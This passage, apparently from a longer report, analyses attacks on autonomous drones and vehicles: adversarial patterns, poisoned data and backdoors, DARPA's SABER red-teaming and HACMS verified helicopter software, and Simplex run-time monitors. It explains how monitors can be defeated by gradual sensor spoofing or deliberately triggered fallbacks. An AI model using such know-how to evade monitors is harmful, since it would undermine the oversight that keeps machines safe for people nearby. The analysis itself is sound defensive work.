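A net gun reaches about nine metres, and Xie and colleagues used one to catch a DJI Mini 4 Pro. Only one of the patterns worked on the three drones. It looks roughly like a standing person, which may be why it worked. Because the others failed, the results suggest that an umbrella alone is not enough. The rates are rough because each drone made only ten flights. A measured rate of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. The team suspects that the larger DJI drone somehow checks its tracker's output, while the two lighter ones do not.

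The paper also reports a 100 per cent success rate, but that figure needs more caution. The researchers had complete knowledge of the tracking models, and somebody carried the drone forward along the ground by hand until the box regained its original size. The seven starting distances ran from 6 to 12 metres. If they were evenly spaced, four of the seven trials began within the 9 metres that counted as success. The crash results are more informative. Patterns designed to keep shrinking the box brought the drone within half a metre every time for both models the team tested them on, while ordinary patterns never did.

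One existing defence, which monitors how the tracker's box moves, raised an alarm on 61 per cent of the basic attacks but only 3 per cent after the team adapted the pattern to avoid it. Another, which compares the tracker with a separate detector and with the person's posture, caught 52 per cent of the adapted attacks, but an ordinary umbrella set it off 66 per cent of the time.

The umbrella is a more realistic threat to drones that watch or follow than to attack drones. Drawing an attack drone closer would not protect its target, so a pattern would have to move the box off the target, and quickly. Xie and colleagues found that their patterns worked well up to about 20 metres and might work at 30 or 40. A drone at 100 km/h covers the last 30 metres in 1.1 seconds. If it can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, even complete deception shifts it by at most ½ × 10 × 1.1² ≈ 6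 metres, which might still leave the target inside the blast.

### The case for doubting these attacks

In the RAND Corporation study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that patterns designed to hide military objects are less dangerous than academic papers imply. They imagined American forces using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy vehicle, and asked how the enemy could counter the search.

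For the main camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a high-desert site while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). They gave the hypothetical attacker every advantage, including complete knowledge of the three detection models. When they added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. Printed patterns on the real Jeep also interfered with the models, but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve them. In an image from a high-definition camera with a 60-degree field of view, a one-metre pattern is about 55 pixels wide at 30 metres and 14 at 120 metres. The researchers estimate that a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field to work against surveillance from a great distance.

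The field test had flaws. Two of the models had not been trained on desert scenes, none had a category for Jeeps, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building. The study also reports no success rates for the field test. But the limit of about 30 metres agrees well with the umbrella results, which came from different patterns and software.

Attackers also rarely have the access and control that laboratory papers assume. The military keeps its models and training data secret, so an enemy usually has to rely on a transfer attack, which is developed against a different model in the hope that it also works on the target. The enemy cannot choose the camera's height or angle. An enemy who has broken into the network to alter images directly could do something more destructive with that access.

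The study's own results partly undercut the point about secrecy. In a test on small, everyday pictures, a model's accuracy fell from 73 per cent to 8 per cent when the attacker knew everything about it, and still fell to 18 per cent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. Zhang and colleagues warn that the pictures were unusually uniform, and the attacker could change every pixel, so the test may overstate what attackers can do. Still, their stronger argument is about distance and viewing angle.

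Cheap drones are also harder to keep secret than spy planes, because thousands come down in enemy territory, where engineers can take them apart, as the Ukrainians did with the V2U.

Zhang and colleagues found that cruder methods often worked better. Lowering the sampling rate of a voice recording by a tenth was hardly audible, yet it confused speaker-recognition software far more than a sophisticated attack did. On simulated radar images, putting a small metal reflector on each vehicle cut a detection score from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining brought it back to 56. Putting tyres on a bomber is a similar measure, cheap and easy to counter once noticed. The study did not cover decoys, so its reassuring results do not apply to them. The distance limit does not apply to decoys either, because they can be as big as the real thing.

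### Poisoned data and backdoors

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written by an expert committee for the US Air Force, partly agrees. It finds that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected systems. But attacks developed on an accessible model may also work on a protected one, and camouflage and deception don't require access to the model.

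The committee was more worried about backdoors planted through poisoned training data, and called testing for every possible trigger "intractable". It recommended guarding the data, having teams simulate attacks and monitoring the model while it runs. It also warned about retraining on data from the field. An air force has to do this to keep up with new conditions, but the enemy appears in those images and can influence what they show.

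The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, told Reuters in late 2024 that it held 2 million hours of footage, which could train military models. No one could check all of it for scenes an enemy had staged to mis-train those models. But the enemy would have to get enough of these scenes filmed and correctly guess how they would later be labeled, which is much harder than adding bad demonstrations to a robot dataset.

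The committee's chapter is expert judgement and reports no experiment of its own, and there is no public case of a poisoned model in a fielded weapon. The chapter differs from the RAND study mostly in subject. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an enemy can hide from a model that nobody has tampered with, so the failure of a pattern on a Jeep is not evidence about a model that someone corrupted before delivery.

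### What SABER has reported

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme to replace such arguments with tests. According to DARPA's *SABER*, no one has demonstrated attacks of this kind in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The programme plans to build a team of mock attackers and have them attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

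The plan addresses several weaknesses of the earlier studies. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the attackers will get different amounts of information about the target, which would show how much secrecy helps the defender. They must also consider colour cameras and lidar together on the ground vehicle, and colour and heat cameras together on the drone. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says earlier work concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

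DARPA has published aims and schedules so far, but no test results. BAE Systems received its contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). The software company Kitware (2026) announced its own contract, worth $4 million, in May. The schedule in SIGNAL Media allows four months for planning, nine for ground vehicles and then a similar period for drones. If it began with the BAE contract, the drone tests would start in 2027. Some of the results will probably stay secret, because a list of working attacks would also help an enemy.

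### Who can still intervene

Self-guidance looks like a good trade for the drone's owner, at least for now. Jamming is cheap, affects everything nearby and is proven to work. The attacks that replace it against self-guided drones take more preparation, and most have been shown only in tests.

| Attack | Drone flown over a radio link | Drone guided by its own camera |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the link | Often ends the mission | Little effect once the drone has its target |
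| Taking over the link | Possible if the link is poorly protected | Nothing to take over while the drone ignores its radio |
| Smoke or fog | Blinds the pilot | Blinds the tracker |
| Decoys | The pilot may notice | The software may not |
| Printed patterns | Hardly affect a pilot | Worked at short range in tests |
| Poisoned training data | Does not affect manual flying | Possible in principle |

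Jamming can still help a defender against these drones. If a drone switches to its own guidance when it loses the link, the defender can choose when that happens. The defender could wait until the drone is near a row of decoys and then jam the link, so that the pilot, who might have told the decoys from real targets, can no longer correct the drone. It is unknown whether anyone has done this on purpose, but it requires only equipment that both armies already have.

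The pilot also loses the power to call off an attack. If a drone locks on 400 metres out, the pilot cannot stop it for the last 14 seconds, which is long enough for an ambulance to drive up or a soldier to raise his hands. In that case a person has at least chosen the target, whereas a drone that flies for an hour and picks its own could meet a situation that nobody considered at launch. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes a drill at a military exercise in Morocco in which a human approved the target. But Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero of the US Army said that systems able to decide for themselves when to fire already exist. He would not say whether anybody had used them in a real operation.

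Jamming also makes it harder for engineers to find out what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that most deceptions work only until the other side notices, because retraining a model against a known trick is easy. But a drone that chases a decoy with its link jammed sends back no picture and usually destroys its own recording, so its owner may know only that it did not return. An optical fibre link would preserve both the picture and the pilot's control, but only within the length of the fibre.

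A designer could also make the drone abandon its attack whenever the tracker's confidence drops or the target changes shape. That would keep the drone from hitting some people by mistake, but it would also let an enemy stop it with a smoke grenade.

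## A helicopter with proven software, and monitors for learned controllers

A rule that makes a drone abandon its attack, or a stop button on a mower, is useless if an intruder can switch it off. The strongest protection is a mathematical proof that the software does exactly what its specification requires, which leaves an intruder few of the usual mistakes to exploit. DARPA tried this on a full-sized helicopter, and professional testers could not get past it. Such proofs do not cover false sensor readings or anything a neural network has learned, so a machine with a learned controller also needs a *run-time monitor*. This is a simple, separately checked program that watches the controller and overrides it when the machine nears an unsafe state.

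### The helicopter that testers took over in an hour

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is 32 feet (10 metres) long and weighs 4,700 pounds (2,100 kilograms). It can fly by itself but carries a safety pilot on test flights. A flight computer keeps it in the air, while a mission computer exchanges messages with the ground station and runs extra equipment such as a camera.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) began by having professional testers attack the original software. According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, the testers broke in within an hour through configuration and memory errors involving third-party components. They could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

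*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the rules for these tests. In each round the testers had six weeks, all the design documents and the complete source code. They had no physical access, because the programme concentrated on remote attacks, which can hit many vehicles at once. The programme also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

### What the engineers proved

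The new mission computer ran on seL4, a small *kernel*. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which parts of the computer each other program may use. seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code took two person-years to write. Proving the code correct took another 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof, which a computer checked.

The main proof shows that the kernel never does anything its specification does not allow. Two further proofs show that programs running on the kernel cannot change data unless the designer's access policy allows this, and cannot gain more rights than the policy gives them.

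Boeing's engineers used this to divide up the mission software, which had been a single program of 87,000 lines. They moved the critical functions into separate compartments and rewrote those functions, and left the camera software in its own compartment. The proofs covered the finished helicopter unevenly, according to accounts by Fisher, Cofer and their colleagues, and by the kernel's developers.

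| Part of the helicopter | Assurance |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Proof that the code matches its specification |
| Geofence, which keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area | Proof that the code matches its specification |
| Software that determines whether the aircraft is on the ground | Proof that the code matches its specification |
| Encryption, ground communication and mission management | A programming language that rules out memory errors but does not guarantee correct behaviour |
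| Network software | Ordinary code, carefully written |
| Camera software | None; the kernel confines it |
| Flight computer's operating system | No proof; the mission computer shields it from outside contact |

Much of the helicopter's software was therefore unproven. The kernel was meant to stop a break-in in one compartment from spreading to the others.

### What the testers could and could not do

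In the second phase DARPA made the test harder by giving the testers administrator rights inside the camera's compartment, as if they had already broken into it. They could run any code there. After six weeks they had not broken out of the compartment or affected the flight of either the helicopter or a small quadcopter with a similar design. In one test they attacked the quadcopter from inside its camera compartment during a flight. Fisher and colleagues say the attack completely destroyed the camera application but left every function needed for flight unaffected.

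In February 2017 the Little Bird flew in Arizona with a safety pilot aboard and faced two attacks during the flight. One came from a virus on a USB device plugged in during maintenance. The other came from malicious code already in the camera software, which tried to change the route and send the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course and the pilot never touched the controls. Hackers at the DEF CON conference later failed to break into the quadcopter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

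This is unusually good evidence for a security method, because the testers knew everything about the design and had easily beaten the earlier version. However, the published accounts come from people who ran the programme or built the software. In their own final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the testers called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack".

The tests did not cover jamming or attackers who steal an operator's identity. The helicopter obeys any properly authenticated command, including one to crash. If Yarbo's mowers had run on proven software but still shared one password, anyone who knew it could have driven them just as easily.

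### What the proofs leave out

Every proof rests on assumptions. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, seL4's proofs assume, among other things, that the hardware works and that about 340 lines of low-level code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. Assumptions like these sometimes turn out to be wrong. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported that random testing had found 325 bugs in programs that translate C code for processors. A few were in CompCert, which has a correctness proof, but they were in an unproven part and in its description of the hardware.

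False sensor data can make a proven program do the wrong thing without violating its proof. If a proven program used lidar to decide whether an aircraft had landed, the false reading that brought down Amazon's drones in Oregon would also make it report that the aircraft was on the ground, which is the correct output for that reading.

The geofence has the same limitation. If it keeps the estimated position within a distance R of the base, and the estimate is wrong by up to e, the true distance D is only certain to satisfy

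D ≤ R + e

In the earlier example, slowly spoofing a hovering drone's satellite signal raised e to almost 600 metres in ten minutes. Even a perfect geofence would let the aircraft stray that far outside its zone.

Confining the camera software does not solve this either, because the camera has to send data to the rest of the system. The Little Bird can lock its camera onto a spot on the ground, calculate its coordinates and circle above it. "So the aircraft is being guided by the camera itself," Cofer says in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). An intruder in the camera's compartment could send false coordinates. The mission software checks the camera's data, but false coordinates inside the permitted zone might well pass.

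Learned behaviour is harder to verify with a proof. A proof shows that a program meets its specification. seL4's specification can define exactly which memory a program may use, but nobody can define a pedestrian that exactly in terms of pixels. An engineer could prove that the toy controller with a backdoor does its calculations without error, and the robot arm would still move the wrong way whenever a blue cup appeared.

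Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) instead treat every network as untrustworthy and build the safeguards around it.

### Two controllers and a switch

In the *Simplex architecture*, an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A much simpler safe controller can do something basic, such as stopping, and a run-time monitor switches control between the two.

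Engineers first have to work out the *recoverable set*, R. It contains every state, meaning every combination of position, speed and so on, from which the safe controller can still bring the machine to safety. The switching rule is then:

use the learned controller if Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R; otherwise use the safe controller

Here x is the current state, Δ is the time until the next check, and Reach(x, Δ) is the set of states the machine could reach by then, whatever the learned controller commands. If all those states are recoverable, the learned controller cannot do irreversible harm before the next check. If any of them is not, the safe controller takes over now, while it can still recover the machine.

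The argument requires no knowledge of the learned controller, so it holds whether the network has an ordinary fault, has misread a sticker or contains a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found. It also explains why the safe controller can be crude. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the two controllers don't need the same capabilities.

The monitor needs protection from intruders, which methods like those of HACMS can provide. Nesti and colleagues divide one computer chip into two isolated parts. The network runs on one, and the sensing, the monitor and the safe controller run on the other. An intruder who breaks into the network's side cannot rewrite the monitor. The Little Bird's geofence was a monitor of this kind, and seL4 protected it from tampering.

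### A car that brakes too late

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It starts to brake after half a second and slows by 5 metres per second every second. To stop, it needs

d = v·t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 metres

The monitor overrides the learned controller and brakes once the gap falls to 50 metres. In practice it has to brake slightly sooner, because it checks the gap every tenth of a second and the car travels 2 metres between checks.

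Now suppose somebody spoofs the distance sensor so that it reads 60 metres when the true gap is 45. The monitor does nothing, although the car can no longer stop in time. If the reading stays 15 metres too high, the monitor brakes when the true gap is 35 metres. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and slows over the remaining 25, so it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 25) ≈ 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h.

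A designer who knows that the sensor is never wrong by more than 15 metres can make the monitor brake at 65 metres. This works for ordinary errors, whose maximum size is known, but an attacker may cause a larger error or hide the obstacle altogether.

A second sensor reveals the problem but does not show which sensor is wrong. If one reads 60 metres and the other 45, either could be false, as when a camera and a lidar disagree about a pedestrian. More computing power won't help, because the two readings do not contain enough information to identify the false one.

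*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) turns this into a general condition. If an attacker can falsify q measurements, a monitor can keep its guarantee only if the machine's safety can still be worked out after removing any 2q measurements. If each sensor measures the gap directly, the monitor needs at least 2q + 1 sensors, which is three for one false reading and five for two. The paper also proves that the condition is sufficient if the measurements contain no random error. It is a preprint about mobile phone networks and includes no vehicle tests, but the impossibility argument applies to any monitor.

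Adding sensors that an attacker cannot influence may be a cheaper solution. In Al-Eryani's example network, three trustworthy counters let the monitor tolerate six false measurements instead of two. The metal prongs on Amazon's older drone were almost such a sensor.

### What monitors cost in practice

The guarantee does not cover how often a monitor intervenes unnecessarily. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how two monitors affected LMDrive, a driving model that takes camera images, lidar data and written instructions. The tests used a simulator, with five runs on each of 16 routes in eight towns. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for collisions and other violations.

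The first monitor braked hard whenever the car would hit something within two seconds at its current speed. It made driving worse on every measure.

| Measure | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score (out of 100) | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| Share of route completed | 44.9% | 33.7% |
| Violation score (1 means none) | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The car kept stopping for false alarms and starting again until the simulator counted it as blocked. LMDrive finishes less than half of an average route even without a monitor, so the figures may not apply to a better driving system. Still, many collision-warning systems use the same two-second threshold.

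A fixed threshold can trigger braking too late or too early. The car in the braking example needs 2.5 seconds' warning at 20 metres per second, so with a two-second rule it would brake too late. At 5 metres per second it needs only one second, so with the same rule it would brake at twice the necessary distance.

The second monitor, a Simplex switch, compared the model's planned direction with the route instruction and checked whether the car was stuck. It never switched to the safe controller in 96 logged runs. Yet the driving score fell from 40.5 to 35.7 when the researchers combined it with their improved written instructions for the model. They blame the monitor's permanent limit on steering and throttle, which cut short the model's sharper swerves. This is plausible because the monitor did not otherwise affect the driving, but they did not repeat the test without the limit. The error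 ranges for the two scores also overlap slightly, so some of the drop may be chance.

Neither test included an attacker, and a test in which the monitor never acts doesn't show that it would act correctly. Nesti and colleagues had better results with real hardware. They report that their monitor coped with the network's failures on a balancing pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and a lidar. The pendulum is an easier case because a few equations describe it, and engineers can calculate which states it can recover from. For the rover, the team instead set limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles.

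### Safe states among other people

In traffic, the recoverable set depends on what other people might do. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car in the example needs 105 metres to stop, but a driver who keeps a two-second gap is only 60 metres behind the car in front. A monitor that treated that car as a wall would brake all the time. A more sensible rule allows for the distance the car in front needs to stop:

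gap = v·t + v² / (2a) − v² / (2b)

Here b is how hard the car in front can brake. If it brakes no harder than the car behind, a gap of 15 metres is enough. If it can slow by 8 metres per second every second, the gap must be 49 metres, and if it hits a lorry and stops dead, 105 metres. Somebody has to choose between these assumptions, because a proof can't settle which to use, and that choice determines which accidents the monitor will not prevent.

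Pedestrians are harder still, since anyone on the pavement could step into the road. To be able to stop within 5 metres, the car would have to slow to 18 km/h whenever it passed one. A monitor that assumes pedestrians will stay on the pavement lets the car drive normally but guarantees much less. PROTEA's judges also had difficulty telling ordinary behaviour from danger, and flagged a household robot for walking towards a bin.

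### Turning the fallback against the machine

A Simplex monitor also gives an attacker a new target. The safe controller is simple and predictable, so an attacker who can trigger it knows what the machine will do next. Triggering it may not require faking anything. A person can step in front of a car, for example. In Al-Eryani's networks, a phone can create a bad radio condition and then report it truthfully, so signature and password checks don't catch it.

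If a car brakes whenever either of two sensors reports danger, an attacker can stop it with one false reading. Al-Eryani proves that even the best possible monitor has this weakness if the attacker can make the danger seem close enough.

How much that matters depends on the fallback. Stopping a warehouse robot delays work by a few minutes, but stopping a car on a motorway or landing a drone in enemy territory may be what the attacker wanted. An attacker could also hold the machine near the boundary so that it keeps switching between controllers. Nesti and colleagues warn that this switching can make the machine unstable. Designers can prevent rapid switching by keeping the safe controller in charge for a minimum time, which was about one second for the Simplex switch on LMDrive.

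### The Defense Science Board's checks

In 2016 the Defense Science Board recommended that autonomous military systems include self-monitoring, redundancy and comparisons with a baseline, so that they can recognise spoofing or intrusion and alert the operator. It also called for "reality checks" on sensor inputs. Work on Simplex helps show what each of these measures can achieve.

Self-monitoring restrains a faulty or poisoned controller if the monitor's readings are accurate and an intruder cannot alter the monitor. Extra sensors make accurate readings more likely, but they must fail independently, and several satellite receivers on one ship do not. Comparison with a baseline can reveal a sudden change, but an attacker who can influence the baseline may shift it gradually, as in the example of the robot arm's collision monitor.

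A reality check compares a reading with what is physically possible. If the gap to an obstacle jumps from 45 to 60 metres in a tenth of a second, the obstacle would have to be moving away at 150 metres per second, so the software can reject the reading. A patient attacker would build up the same 15-metre error over five seconds. The readings would then look like those from a slow cyclist moving away at 3 metres per second, and would pass the check. Another sensor that measures the object's speed could expose the deception, so reality checks work best combined with redundancy.

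The Board wanted these checks to alert an operator. That makes sense on a ship, where the crew may have several minutes to respond. In the braking example, the monitor has to act without human input, and the alert mainly helps investigators afterwards.
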